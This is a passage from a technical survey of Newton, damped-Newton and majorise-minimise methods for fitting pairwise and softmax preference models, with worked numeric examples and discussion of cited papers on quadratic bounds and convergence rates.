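Let $h$ be the full Newton step and $b$ the largest amount by which it moves any gap. Write $\varphi(t)=L(\theta+th)$ for the loss after a fraction $t$ of the step, and let $\lambda^2=g^\top H^{-1}g$. The number $\lambda$ is the Newton decrement, a measure of the gradient that accounts for curvature. At the start of the step the slope of $\varphi$ is $-\lambda^2$ and its curvature is $\lambda^2$. After a fraction $t$ no gap has moved by more than $bt$, so the curvature is at most $\lambda^2e^{bt}$. Integrating once, and then again, gives

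$$\varphi'(t)\le\lambda^2\Big(\frac{e^{bt}-1}{b}-1\Big),\qquad \varphi(t)-\varphi(0)\le\lambda^2\Big(\frac{e^{bt}-1-bt}{b^2}-t\Big).$$

At $t=1$ the last expression is negative if $e^b<1+b+b^2$, which holds for $b$ up to about 1.79. A full step that moves no gap by more than 1.79 therefore lowers the loss.

For longer steps, follow the line only as long as the slope is sure to be downhill. The bound on $\varphi'(t)$ reaches zero when $e^{bt}=1+b$, that is, at

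$$t=\frac{\log(1+b)}{b}.$$

Sun and Tran-Dinh (2017), in *Generalized Self-Concordant Functions*, derive this step length for losses of this type, with $b$ equal to the constant $M$ times the Euclidean length of the full step. They prove that a step of this length always lowers the loss and that convergence is still quadratic near a unique minimum. The damping fades as the steps become short because $\log(1+b)/b$ approaches 1.

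For a single pair, if the full step has length $b$, the damped step moves the gap by $\log(1+b)$. For the even pair at a gap of 3, the full step is 10.02 and the damped step is $\log 11.02\approx2.40$, which brings the gap to 0.60. The next gaps are 0.107, 0.005 and 0.00001. For large $x$, $\log(1+\sinh x)$ is about $x-\log 2$, so one damped step from any large gap lands near $\log 2\approx0.69$, which is hardly worse than starting from 3. In the nine-to-one example, one damped step from far to the right lands near $\log10\approx2.30$, about 0.1 from the answer.

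In the dataset with 522 comparisons, when the code weight is 4.33, the full step would change one kind of gap by 2,802 and take the code weight to −1,397. A damped step based on the actual changes in the gaps takes it to 0.36. If $b$ is instead the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the step, as in the theorem, it is about 11,300 and the damped step takes the code weight to 3.17. Both damped steps are safe, but using the actual changes makes much faster progress here, and computing them takes one multiplication of the features by the step.

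Lowering the loss once is less than converging quadratically from then on. Bach's condition for that uses

$$s=\frac{R\lambda}{\sqrt{\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If $s\le\tfrac12$, a unique finite minimum exists, and each full step at least squares $s$, so that it goes from 1/2 to at most 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Sun and Tran-Dinh have a stricter threshold of about 0.13, and they suggest damped steps until it is met and full steps afterwards.

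These regions are smaller than the range from which full steps converge. For the even pair, $s=|\sinh x|$, so Bach's condition covers gaps up to 0.48 and the stricter one covers gaps up to 0.13, but full steps converge from any gap below 2.18. The condition also never holds when there is no finite fit. If one response won every comparison, the full step is $1+e^{-\Delta}$, which always exceeds 1. Starting from zero, the gap goes to 2, 3.14, 4.18 and 5.19, and it keeps growing by about one unit per step.

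A ridge term makes the loss self-concordant in the classical sense too, but with a constant that grows as the ridge weight shrinks. Sun and Tran-Dinh show that the classical damped step is then always shorter than theirs. For the even pair at a gap of 3, with a ridge weight of 0.01, the classical step is 4.5 percent of the full step, while the step from the formula above is 24.5 percent.

Tsipinakis and Parpas (2025), in *Convergence rates of Newton's method for strongly self-concordant minimization*, show that a still stronger condition enlarges the region of quadratic convergence, from a decrement of about $0.76/M$ to about $1.31/M$. They list the softmax loss with a ridge term as an example, with $M=2$, but this can't hold for their printed formula when the ridge is small. With a ridge curvature of 0.01, a pair's curvature differs by 0.24 between reward gaps of 0 and 5, while their definition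 would allow only 0.01. The result therefore doesn't apply to lightly penalised reward models without further conditions.

### Line search, ridge terms and shifted Hessians

There are other ways to control the step. The table compares where each takes the even pair from a gap of 3.

| Method | Next gap | Guarantee | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step | −7.02 | none far from the minimum | none |
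| Full step, ridge weight 0.01 | −6.65 | a finite minimum exists | none |
| Line search by halving | −2.01 | lower loss at every step | a few evaluations of the loss |
| Damped step | 0.60 | lower loss at every step | the change in each gap |
| Hessian shift of 0.1 | −0.12 | with a line search, convergence to an existing minimum | a new linear system for each trial |

A backtracking line search tries the full step and halves it until the loss has fallen by at least a small fraction of the decrease the slope predicts. It needs no constants describing the loss, and it always finds an acceptable step eventually because the Newton direction points downhill. With this search, the method converges from any start when a finite and unique fit exists. On the even pair, it goes from 3 to −2.01, 1.65, −0.86 and 0.11. For a linear reward, once the program has computed how the full step changes each gap,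 evaluating the loss at any fraction of the step takes only a few operations per comparison.

A ridge term keeps the gaps finite, but it doesn't guarantee that full steps converge. With a ridge weight of 0.01, the even pair's gap goes from 3 to −6.65, 129 and −200, and then alternates between 200 and −200 forever. Far from zero, the logistic curvature vanishes and only the ridge's curvature is left, which is so small relative to the slope that the steps overshoot. A ridge weight of 1 would make the steps converge in this example, but it would distort fits that the data support well.

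In *Globally Convergent Newton Methods for Ill-conditioned Generalized Self-concordant Losses*, Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi (2019) use a large ridge only temporarily. Their scheme, which applies to both the logistic and the softmax loss, works as follows.

1. Start at zero with a ridge weight so large that zero already lies in the region of fast convergence.
2. Take two Newton steps, which may be approximate.
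3. Reduce the ridge weight by a factor small enough that the current point lies in the fast region of the new problem, and repeat.
4. When the ridge weight reaches its intended value, take the remaining steps needed for the desired precision.

The motivation is that the fast region of the final problem shrinks with the square root of its ridge weight. Reaching it by gradient methods or backtracking, they argue, usually takes a number of steps proportional to the square root of the largest curvature divided by the ridge weight. With the ridge weight now written $\lambda$ and the solution $\theta_\lambda$, their theorem limits the number of reductions to

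$$(3+11R\|\theta_\lambda\|)\,\log\frac{7R\|\nabla f(0)\|}{\lambda},$$

where $f$ is the mean loss without the ridge. The ridge weight enters only through a logarithm, provided that the solution stays bounded as the ridge shrinks. It does if the unpenalised loss has a minimum. On separable data the weights keep growing, and the advantage erodes.

The constants are large. With features of length at most 1, a ridge weight of $10^{-6}$ and a solution of length 10, the formula allows about 1,700 reductions with two steps each. According to the paper, a much larger, fixed reduction suffices under additional conditions.

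Marteau-Ferey and colleagues fitted logistic classifiers to two physics datasets of 5 million and 11 million examples on one graphics processor. Cross-validation chose ridge weights of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-9}$. Their method converged in about a tenth as many passes over the data as an accelerated stochastic gradient method, and its test error on the smaller dataset was 19.5 percent, against 19.6 percent for the best earlier result. The results show that second-order methods can be worth using when the loss is very unevenly curved. The experiments didn't include a Newton method with a line search or damping, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from decreasing the ridge.

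Another approach changes the Hessian but not the loss. Kan, Nagy and Ruthotto (2024), in *LSEMINK*, point out that when the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the Hessian of the softmax loss is nearly zero, but the gradient may not be small. In double precision, computing $p(1-p)$ directly gives exactly zero once the gap exceeds about 37, and the quadratic approximation then has no minimum.

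Their method, also called LSEMINK, adds a multiple of the features' own matrix. For pairwise comparisons written in terms of gaps, it solves

$$\Big(H+\beta\sum_nz_nz_n^\top\Big)h=-g.$$

The shift adds curvature in every direction except those that the data leave undetermined, which change no gap. It does not move the minimum, as a ridge term would, because the step is still zero only where the gradient is zero. The method doubles $\beta$ until the step passes a line-search test, and halves it after a step that passes on the first try. Kan and colleagues prove that the method converges to a minimum from any starting point, provided that the loss has one.

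The program solves the system approximately without forming the Hessian, using at most 20 conjugate gradient iterations, each of which only multiplies the features by a vector. But it must solve the system again for every new value of $\beta$. Shifting by a multiple of the identity matrix lets the program reuse its work, but this was slower overall in the tests.

| Test | Newton with line search | Identity shift | LSEMINK |
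|---|---|---|---|
| 100 handwritten digits, 1,000 features | 2.23 s | 3.03 s | 1.70 s |
| Softmax-type loss at temperature 0.1 | 0.09 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| The same at temperature 0.001 | failed | 0.80 s | 0.27 s |

On the digits, Newton's method with a line search failed near the end, when the Hessian vanished. At the lowest temperature tested, 0.00001, none of the line-search methods came close to the minimum. LSEMINK stopped at a loss of 1.44, while general-purpose convex solvers reached 0.945. With 50,000 images, those solvers didn't finish within 30 minutes, while the line-search methods took about 30 seconds and reached similar accuracy to one another.

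The theorem does not apply to the test with 100 digits, because the model fits those labels perfectly and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. The good result on that test shows that the method keeps making progress numerically on separable data.

### The cost of the Hessian and a ranking system that uses it

For $n$ comparisons and $k$ features, forming the Hessian takes about $nk^2$ multiplications and solving the system takes about $k^3/3$. With 100,000 comparisons and embeddings of 4,096 coordinates, that is about 1.7 trillion multiplications to form the Hessian and 23 billion to solve the system. Conjugate gradients are appealing because they avoid forming the matrix, as is replacing the changing Hessian with its fixed upper bound, because the same matrix can then be used for every step.

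*An hybrid stochastic Newton algorithm for logistic regression* (Bercu, Fredes and Gbaguidi, 2025) describes a stochastic version of Newton's method that processes one observation at a time. Each step updates the inverse of an estimated Hessian directly, which takes computation proportional to $k^2$. The estimate combines the usual weight $p(1-p)$ with the squared prediction error, which has the same average at the true parameters. Earlier versions had to keep the weights artificially away from zero to guarantee convergence. Bercu and colleagues prove convergence without this restriction, assuming that the features are bounded and the logistic model is correct.

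In a score table the Hessian is small, and its inverse is useful in its own right. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a system at Google DeepMind and Kaggle that ranks language models by having them play games against each other. For each game separately, the scheduler fits Bradley-Terry scores by Newton's method to the pairwise loss plus a penalty, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss. With $C$ the inverse of the penalised Hessian at the fit, it approximates the variance of the gap between models $i$ and $j$ by

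$$V_{ij}=C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}.$$

In the electrical picture of the Hessian, $V_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two models, including any curvature from the penalty. The scheduler divides the size of the fitted gap by $\sqrt{V_{ij}}$ and converts the result into a confidence that the two models are in the right order. Once that confidence exceeds 95 percent, the scheduler starts to reduce the number of further matches planned for the pair.

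In the nine-to-one example without a penalty, the curvature is 0.9, so the variance is 1.11 and the gap is 2.08 standard errors from zero. That gives a confidence of 98 percent, high enough that the scheduler would already cut back on matches. Plomecka and colleagues call this confidence a scheduling signal and don't claim that it is a calibrated probability, which is prudent with so few games and such a lopsided record.

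In deployment the scheduler saved 61.7 percent of the matches. That figure overstates the savings in two team games, where the system counted each match four times, but the scheduler saved 61.9 percent in the other eight games. The savings come from the stopping rule, so a different solver that reached the same fit and computed the same inverse would save as much. The public leaderboard combines all ten games. The team fits its scores by minorisation-maximisation, which needs no Hessian, and gets its error bars by refitting the model to 500 resampled datasets.

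## Majorisation with quadratic bounds: guaranteed descent at a known rate

A full Newton step overshoots when the loss curves more sharply ahead than at the current point. In 1988 Böhning and Lindsay proposed dividing the slope by an upper bound on the curvature instead. Every step then lowers the loss, from any starting point and without a line search. But the method converges more slowly than Newton's. Near the best fit, each step leaves a fixed fraction of the error, which is close to 1 when preferences are decisive.

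### Why the loss never rises

Let $B$ be a fixed matrix with $H(\theta)\preceq B$ for all weights $\theta$. The method repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Form the quadratic $Q(h)=L(\theta)+g^\top h+\tfrac12h^\top Bh$.
3. Move to the minimum of $Q$, which is at $h=-B^{-1}g$.

The only change from Newton's method is that $B$ replaces $H$. By Taylor's theorem, the loss after a move $h$ is exactly

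$$L(\theta+h)=L(\theta)+g^\top h+\tfrac12h^\top H(\xi)h$$

for some point $\xi$ between $\theta$ and $\theta+h$. Since $H(\xi)\preceq B$, the right-hand side is at most $Q(h)$. The two functions agree at $h=0$, so $Q$ is a majoriser. Its minimum value is $L(\theta)-\tfrac12g^\top B^{-1}g$, and therefore

$$L(\theta_{\text{new}})\le L(\theta)-\tfrac12g^\top B^{-1}g.$$

The loss falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. Because the pairwise loss is never negative, the total reduction cannot exceed the starting loss, so the gradient must tend to zero. If a unique finite fit exists, the weights converge to it. On separable data the gradient also tends to zero, but the weights grow without limit, though slowly. For a pair with ten wins to none, the reward gap is only about 8.3 after 1,000 steps, while each full Newton step adds roughly one unit.

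Methods of this kind are called majorise-minimise, or MM. In work that maximises the likelihood, MM stands for minorise-maximise. Zermelo's algorithm for score tables is also an MM method, but its majoriser isn't quadratic.

The evenly split pair shows the gain in stability. With two comparisons the curvature is at most $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, so each step changes the gap from $x$ to $x-2\tanh(x/2)$. Starting from a gap of 3, where full Newton steps diverge, the next four gaps are 1.19, 0.123, 0.00015 and about $3\times10^{-13}$. No step moves the gap by more than 2, because $\tanh$ stays below 1, so a start at 551 would still converge but take about 275 steps. In Böhning and Lindsay's picture of areas, the rectangle is at least as tall as the curve everywhere, so it is too narrow and the step stops short of the minimum.

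### One matrix for every step

For a linear reward, the upper bound on the Hessian gives the update

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+4\Big(\sum_nz_nz_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_n(1-p_n)z_n.$$

The bound's matrix depends only on the features, so a program can factorise it once into two triangular matrices and reuse the factors. Each later step then needs only the new probabilities, the gradient and two triangular solves. If the fit starts at zero, the first step is the full Newton step. After that, the Newton weights $p_n(1-p_n)$ shrink, while the bound's weights stay at 1/4.

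### The convergence factor

Near the best fit $\theta^*$, the gradient is approximately $H^*e$, where $e$ is the current error in the weights and $H^*$ the Hessian at $\theta^*$. One step therefore turns the error into

$$e_{\text{new}}\approx(I-B^{-1}H^*)\,e.$$

Suppose $H^*v=\rho Bv$ for some direction $v$ and number $\rho$. An error along $v$ then shrinks to $1-\rho$ times its size. Each $\rho$ is the ratio of the true curvature to the bound in that direction, so it lies between 0 and 1. After many steps the slowest direction dominates, and the convergence factor is

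$$1-\min_v\frac{v^\top H^*v}{v^\top Bv},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that the data determine. Böhning and Lindsay also derive the rate from $I-B^{-1}H^*$, but the last line of their proof subtracts the largest ratio from 1. That gives the speed of the fastest direction, whereas the smallest ratio sets the overall rate.

For a single pair compared $m$ times, with win share $p$, the curvature at the fit is $m\,p(1-p)$ and the bound is $m/4$. The factor is

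$$1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2.$$

In the nine-to-one example this factor is 0.64, so each extra decimal digit takes about 5 steps. At ninety-nine to one it is 0.96, and each digit takes about 57 steps. In the nine-to-one example, the first five steps from zero give gaps of 1.600, 1.872, 2.005, 2.080 and 2.124. After ten steps the error is still 0.0075, while Newton's method reaches an error of 0.000009 after four steps. For the even pair the factor is zero because the bound is exact at the solution, which is why the iteration from 3 finishes so quickly.

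With several weights, the same calculation gives an average over comparisons. For a linear reward, the fraction of the error that remains in direction $v$ is

$$1-\rho=\frac{\sum_n(2p_n-1)^2(z_n^\top v)^2}{\sum_n(z_n^\top v)^2}.$$

Convergence is slow when nearly all the comparisons that bear on some direction in weight space are lopsided. A few lopsided comparisons barely slow it if closer ones bear on the same direction. In the dataset of 522 comparisons on which Newton's method diverges even from zero, the close comparisons dominate in both directions. Each majorisation step there multiplies the error by about 0.72, so gaining a decimal digit of accuracy takes about seven steps.

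However, if every informative comparison in some direction has a gap of 10, each additional digit of accuracy takes about 12,700 steps. Curvature falls exponentially as gaps grow, which makes large gaps both hard to estimate and slow to compute with a fixed bound.

### The softmax version

For a single menu with free rewards, let $q_k$ be the share of people who chose option $k$ and $p_k$ the model's current probability. The bound of 1/2 on the curvature gives the update

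$$r_k\leftarrow r_k+2(q_k-p_k).$$

If the rewards are linear in features, the fixed matrix is the sum of the bounds for the individual menus. The step is the inverse of this matrix times the difference between the features of the chosen options and their expected values under the model.

In Böhning's problem, with a feature vector $x_n$ for each observation and weights $\beta_h$ for each category, the inverse of the bound is a Kronecker product of two small inverses when the weights of category 0 are held at zero:

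$$B^{-1}=2\,(I+\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)\otimes\Big(\sum_nx_nx_n^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying this by the gradient gives, for each category $h$,

$$\beta_h\leftarrow\beta_h+2\Big(\sum_nx_nx_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_nx_n\big[(y_{nh}-p_{nh})-(y_{n0}-p_{n0})\big],$$

where $y_{nh}$ is 1 if observation $n$ fell in category $h$ and 0 otherwise. With two categories the two differences are equal and opposite, and the 2 becomes the 4 of the pairwise update.

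Böhning's example has six categories and ten features. Newton's method must invert a 50-by-50 matrix at every step, while the bound requires inverting a 10-by-10 matrix only once. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so each 50-by-50 inversion takes about 125 times as much work as the 10-by-10 one.

When the best-fitting weights are zero, the algorithm converges faster than linearly only if there are two categories, though Böhning states the result without this restriction. If $K$ options have equal probabilities, the curvature is $1/K$ and the bound is 1/2, so the convergence factor is $1-2/K$. For his six categories that is 2/3, or about six steps per decimal digit of accuracy. With 100 options it is 0.98, even though no preference is decisive. Convergence is slow because the fixed bound allows for two options sharing all the probability, which is far from the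 truth when there are many similar options.

Böhning and Lindsay describe a way to recover part of this loss. They apply it to Cox regression for survival times, whose likelihood has the form of a sequence of softmax choices. They first compute the direction $h$ of the step, then how much it would change each option's reward. If the changes within a menu range from $a$ to $b$, that menu's curvature along the step is at most $(b-a)^2/4$, which can be well below the general bound. Dividing the slope along $h$ by the sum of these smaller bounds gives a longer step that still never raises the loss. If one reward in a menu of four rises by 3 and the others fall by 1, the bound drops from 6 to 4, and the step can be 1.5 times as long. With only two options per menu, the two bounds are equal, so the step length doesn't change.

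### Cheap steps against few steps

On Böhning and Lindsay's price-reduction data, starting from zero, the fixed bound took seven steps to reach four correct digits in the weights, and Newton's method took three. The loss reached four correct digits sooner, after four steps with the bound or two with Newton's method. The first step, which is the same for both methods, reduced the loss from 693.15 to 585.90, and it then fell to 584.38. Starting from 0.15 and 0.15, where Newton's method produces values in the billions, the fixed bound took ten steps.

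Their printed iterates agree with the theory. The constant term takes the values −1.9027, −2.0977, −2.1563, −2.1756 and −2.1821 as it approaches −2.1855, and towards the end each error is about 0.34 times the one before. The formula $(2p-1)^2$ would give this factor if every predicted probability were about 0.79 or 0.21.

They also ran a simulation with 300 observations and between 2 and 15 features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with ten trials for each number of features. They measured the processor time each method needed on a Prime 2250 minicomputer to reach four correct digits. Newton's method took a fairly constant number of steps, but the time its matrix operations took rose steeply with the number of features. The fixed bound was faster in every case, and its lead widened as features were added.

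The design favoured the bound. The outcomes were coin tosses with no relation to the features, so the best-fitting weights were near zero, where the bound is almost exact. Böhning and Lindsay chose this setting to model a search through many mostly irrelevant variables. They also checked whether the bound's advantage shrank as the best-fitting weights moved away from zero, and saw some sign that it did. Preference data with decisive comparisons give weights further from zero than any in the simulation.

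With $n$ comparisons and $k$ features, forming the Hessian takes about $nk^2$ multiplications, and computing the gaps and the gradient takes about $2nk$. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, one Newton step therefore takes about as much computation as $k/2$ steps with a fixed matrix. Suppose a damped Newton method would finish in six steps. The fixed bound forms one matrix instead of six, so it takes less computation if it finishes within about $5k/2$ steps.

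- With 10 features the allowance is 25 steps, enough for nearly five digits at nine to one.
- At ninety-nine to one, six digits take about 340 steps, so the fixed bound is cheaper with more than about 140 features.
- With 4,096 features the allowance is about 10,000 steps. That is enough for six digits as long as the gaps in the slowest direction stay below about 8.

The fixed bound is therefore the better choice for large embeddings unless preferences are extreme. With only a few features, a Newton step takes so little computation that the main reason to use the bound is its guaranteed descent, which damped Newton steps also provide.

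### A bound that follows the current point

The bound of 1/4 is exact only at a gap of zero. At large gaps a flatter quadratic can still lie above the loss. In 2000 Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan found one by separating the straight part of the pairwise loss from the rest:

$$\log(1+e^{-x})=-\frac x2+f(x),\qquad f(x)=\log\big(e^{x/2}+e^{-x/2}\big).$$

The function $f$ is symmetric about zero, so it can be written as a function of $s=x^2$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $\tanh(\sqrt s/2)/(4\sqrt s)$, which decreases as $s$ grows. Hence $f$ is concave in $s$ and lies on or below its tangent line at any point. A line in $s$ is a quadratic in $x$. If the current gap is $\Delta$, the tangent at $s=\Delta^2$ gives

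$$f(x)\le f(\Delta)+\frac{w(\Delta)}2(x^2-\Delta^2),\qquad w(\Delta)=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}.$$

The right-hand side has curvature $w(\Delta)$ in $x$, which is 1/4 at a gap of zero. It falls off roughly as $1/(2|\Delta|)$, far more slowly than the true curvature. At a gap of $\log 9$, the bound's curvature is 0.182 and the true curvature is 0.09.

No quadratic with curvature below $w(\Delta)$ can touch $f$ at $\Delta$ without falling below it elsewhere. Anceschi, Rigon and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Optimal lower bounds for logistic log-likelihoods*. A quadratic that touches $f$ at $\Delta$ with the same slope is determined by its curvature $c$. At $-\Delta$ its value is $f(\Delta)-2\Delta f'(\Delta)+2c\Delta^2$, which must be at least $f(-\Delta)=f(\Delta)$, so $c\ge f'(\Delta)/\Delta=w(\Delta)$. De Leeuw and Kenneth Lange proved the same optimality in 2009 by a different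 argument.

To fit a linear reward with this bound, one replaces the Newton weights $p_n(1-p_n)$ by $w_n=w(z_n^\top\theta)$. Since $w(x)\,x=\sigma(x)-\tfrac12$, the update simplifies to

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\Big(\sum_nw_nz_nz_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\,\frac12\sum_nz_n.$$

This is a weighted regression in which each comparison has a target gap of $1/(2w_n)$. At a gap of −3, the weight is 0.151 and the target is 3.3, whereas Newton's target is about 18. For the even pair, the two differences $z_n$ cancel in the sum on the right, so the method reaches zero in one step from any starting point.

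The descent proof carries over, because it only needs a quadratic that lies on or above the loss and touches it at the current point. The convergence factor for a single pair is now

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{w(\Delta)}=1-\frac{\Delta}{\sinh\Delta},$$

evaluated at the best-fitting gap. At nine to one it is 0.51 instead of 0.64, and at ninety-nine to one 0.91 instead of 0.96. Steps per digit fall from 5.2 to 3.4 and from 57 to 24. At large gaps the new bound is faster by a factor of about $\Delta/2$, so the number of steps still grows almost exponentially with the gap.

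The weights $w_n$, and therefore the matrix, change at every step, so each step takes about as much computation as a Newton step. For a plain fit, a damped Newton method is usually the better choice, since it also lowers the loss at every step and converges quadratically.

### The same bound from hidden variables

The Jaakkola-Jordan method has a second derivation, which explains much of its use in statistics. A Pólya-Gamma variable $W$ is a positive random quantity, defined as an infinite weighted sum of gamma variables. For the standard version, the average of $e^{-Wx^2/2}$ over $W$ equals $1/\cosh(x/2)$, and therefore

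$$\sigma(x)=\frac{e^{x/2}}{2\cosh(x/2)}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\big[e^{x/2-Wx^2/2}\big].$$

If we knew the value of $W$ for each comparison, the log-likelihood would be $x/2-Wx^2/2$ plus a constant, and one regression would find the best weights. Because $W$ is hidden, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between replacing each $W$ by its mean given the current gap $\Delta$ and solving the resulting regression. That mean is $\tanh(\Delta/2)/(2\Delta)$, which equals the curvature in the Jaakkola-Jordan bound.

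*Expectation-maximization for logistic regression* (2013) uses the Pólya-Gamma representation to construct an EM algorithm for logistic regression, to which Böhning and Lindsay had written in 1988 that EM was not applicable. *Conditionally conjugate mean-field variational Bayes for logistic models* (2017) proves that Jaakkola and Jordan's routine is this EM algorithm and that it converges faster than the algorithm based on the fixed bound. The link to EM matters most when the logistic model is part of a larger model. With missing features, for example, the EM update often stays simple, while Newton's method takes a very different form.

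Henderson and Ouyang (2023), in *Parameter-Expanded ECME Algorithms for Logistic and Penalized Logistic Regression*, speed up the EM method by adding a second operation to each step. After solving the regression, they multiply the weight vector by the factor that maximises the actual likelihood. For a single pair, this finds the best gap at once, because the gap is the only quantity to fit. With several weights, it helps most when the overall scale of the rewards converges slowly. This is plausibly the case when preferences are decisive, since scaling all the weights changes the largest gaps most.

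In the simulations, the method was consistently faster than plain EM and, in some settings, somewhat competitive with Newton's method. It also converged on examples where Newton's method often diverged. Those examples used undamped Newton, so the failures are not evidence against a version with a line search.

### Beyond quadratics

As no quadratic can improve on Jaakkola and Jordan's, Anceschi and colleagues enlarge the class. They add a multiple of $|x|$, which gives the majoriser a kink at zero:

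$$f(x)\le f(\Delta)+\frac u2(x^2-\Delta^2)+\nu\,(|x|-|\Delta|).$$

Two conditions determine the coefficients. The slope must match at the current gap, and the bound must touch $f$ at zero as well as at $\pm\Delta$. The result is

$$u=2w(\Delta)-\frac{2\log\cosh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta^2},\qquad \nu=|\Delta|\,(w(\Delta)-u).$$

They prove that this function lies on or above $f$, that it is never looser than the Jaakkola-Jordan bound, and that it is the tightest of its form. At a gap of $\log9$ its curvature is 0.152. Near a fit with a nonzero gap, only $u$ affects the convergence factor, which is about 0.41 at odds of nine to one and 0.84 at ninety-nine to one. The table shows how many steps are needed per decimal digit of accuracy for a single pair under each bound.

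| Win share | Gap | Fixed bound | Jaakkola-Jordan | With a kink at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 57 | 24 | 13 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 575 | 165 | 65 |

The extra term makes each step harder because the majoriser is now a generalised lasso, a weighted regression with an absolute-value penalty on every gap, and minimising it requires quadratic programming. If there are more features than observations, the computing time per step grows at the same rate as for a quadratic bound. If there are fewer, it grows with the cube of the number of observations, which rules out the method in this form for 100,000 comparisons.

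Anceschi and colleagues tested the bounds on data with few observations and many features, where they expected an advantage. They used one dataset to distinguish two types of leukaemia in 35 people from 3,571 gene measurements, and another to relate inflammatory bowel disease in 40 patients to 9,171 measurements of metabolites and microbes. Both fits included a ridge penalty. The fits took fewer steps with tighter bounds, and the new bound also had the shortest total running time.

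All three bounds coincide when the gaps are zero, so the tighter ones offer no advantage when the fit starts at zero. Starting with a constant term of 10 and all other weights at zero reduced the number of steps further. These datasets resemble a small preference study with large embeddings, but not so much the usual case of many comparisons per feature. A later version of the paper, *Optimal and computationally tractable lower bounds for logistic log-likelihoods* by Anceschi, Castiglione and colleagues, adds approximate Bayesian fits, in which the new bound is more accurate than the usual quadratic ones.

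### Sharper bounds for softmax

Adapting the bound to the current rewards can help more when there are more than two options, because the fixed bound is then loose even when all rewards are equal. Researchers have done this in several ways.

De Leeuw looks for the smallest number $\delta$ such that a quadratic with curvature $\delta$ in every direction lies above the loss. For two options this gives $\tanh(\Delta/2)/\Delta$, which is the Jaakkola-Jordan bound measured in the plane of the two rewards. For $K$ equal rewards he finds

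$$\delta=\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)\log(K-1)}.$$

With four options this is 0.303, compared with a true curvature of 0.25 and a fixed bound of 0.5. The convergence factor falls from 0.5 to 0.18. For most other rewards he has no formula, so a program has to search for $\delta$ at each step. He offers these as partial results and reports no timings.

Browne and McNicholas (2015), in *Multivariate sharp quadratic bounds via Σ-strong convexity and the Fenchel connection*, work with the inverse of the Hessian, since a lower bound on the inverse is an upper bound on the Hessian. With one option's reward fixed at zero, the inverse is a simple combination of the numbers $1/p_k$. Böhning's bound amounts to replacing each of them by 2. Browne and McNicholas replace $1/p$ by

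$$2\max\left\{\frac{p-1-\log p}{(1-p)^2},\,1\right\},$$

which is 3.46 for an option with probability 0.1 and stays at 2 for probabilities above about 0.316. For a pair at nine to one, this bounds the curvature in the gap by 0.183, almost as tight as the optimal 0.182.

They compared their bound with Böhning's on simulated data, repeating each setting 100 times from random starts. In the largest setting, with 1,000 observations and five sets of weights, the average number of steps fell from 195 with Böhning's bound to 73 with theirs, and the average time fell from 16.9 to 8.4 seconds. In the smallest problems, with two sets of weights, the two bounds took about the same time. The number of steps varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 236 for Böhning's bound and 113 for theirs in the largest setting.

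Each step took about a third longer with the new bound in that setting. This slowdown is likely to grow with the number of features, because the adaptive matrix changes at every step and must be factorised each time, whereas Böhning's needs factorising only once.

Jebara and Choromanska, in *Majorization for CRFs and Latent Likelihoods*, build the bound one option at a time. Their algorithm keeps a running total of the exponentiated rewards and a running average of the features, and treats each new option and everything added so far as the two sides of a pair. The gap between the two sides is the logarithm of the ratio of the new option's exponentiated reward to the running total. The Jaakkola-Jordan formula then gives the curvature to add in the direction of the feature difference. With two options, the result is exactly the Jaakkola-Jordan bound. With more options, it depends slightly on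 their order, though Jebara and Choromanska saw no significant effect in their experiments.

For four options with equal and freely adjustable rewards, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | Curvature allowed | Convergence factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | 0.5 in every direction | 0.50 |
| Lower bound on the inverse | 0.44 in every direction | 0.43 |
| One option at a time | 0.50, 0.36 and 0.30 | 0.50 |
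| Smallest uniform curvature | 0.30 in every direction | 0.18 |

Adding the options one by one leaves the first two with the full bound for an isolated pair, so convergence is no faster than before in the slowest direction, although it is faster in the other two. However, the method works well with very large menus. If the options are built from parts, such as the possible labellings of a sentence, the algorithm can compute the bound without listing them all. It can also approximate the curvature matrix by a few important directions plus a diagonal, which makes the computation per step nearly proportional to the number of features.

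Jebara and Choromanska prove a limit on the number of steps that does not depend on the gaps. For pairs, with a ridge weight $\lambda$ per observation and features no longer than $r$, the fraction of the possible improvement in the penalised loss that is still missing falls to $\varepsilon$ within about

$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1+\lambda/r^2)}$$

steps. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $r=1$, that is about 230 steps per decimal digit. At $\lambda=10^{-6}$ it is 2.3 million, so the guarantee is useful only for fits with a substantial penalty.

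Their experiments compare the low-rank version with L-BFGS, a widely used method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. On a two-class problem with 83,679 examples and 632 features, the low-rank version took 9 steps and 28 seconds to reach the same solution that L-BFGS reached in 47 steps and 881 seconds. On three other classification tasks, it took a fifth to half as many steps as L-BFGS and 40 to 60 percent of the time.

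The first result is less decisive than it looks. According to the paper's analysis, a step of either method should take about the same time, yet an L-BFGS step took six times as long. Much of the difference in time therefore probably comes from the implementation or from line searches. All four fits also used ridge weights of 10 or 100, which keep the gaps small and the bound close to the true curvature.

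## Iterations for score tables and the role of who is compared with whom

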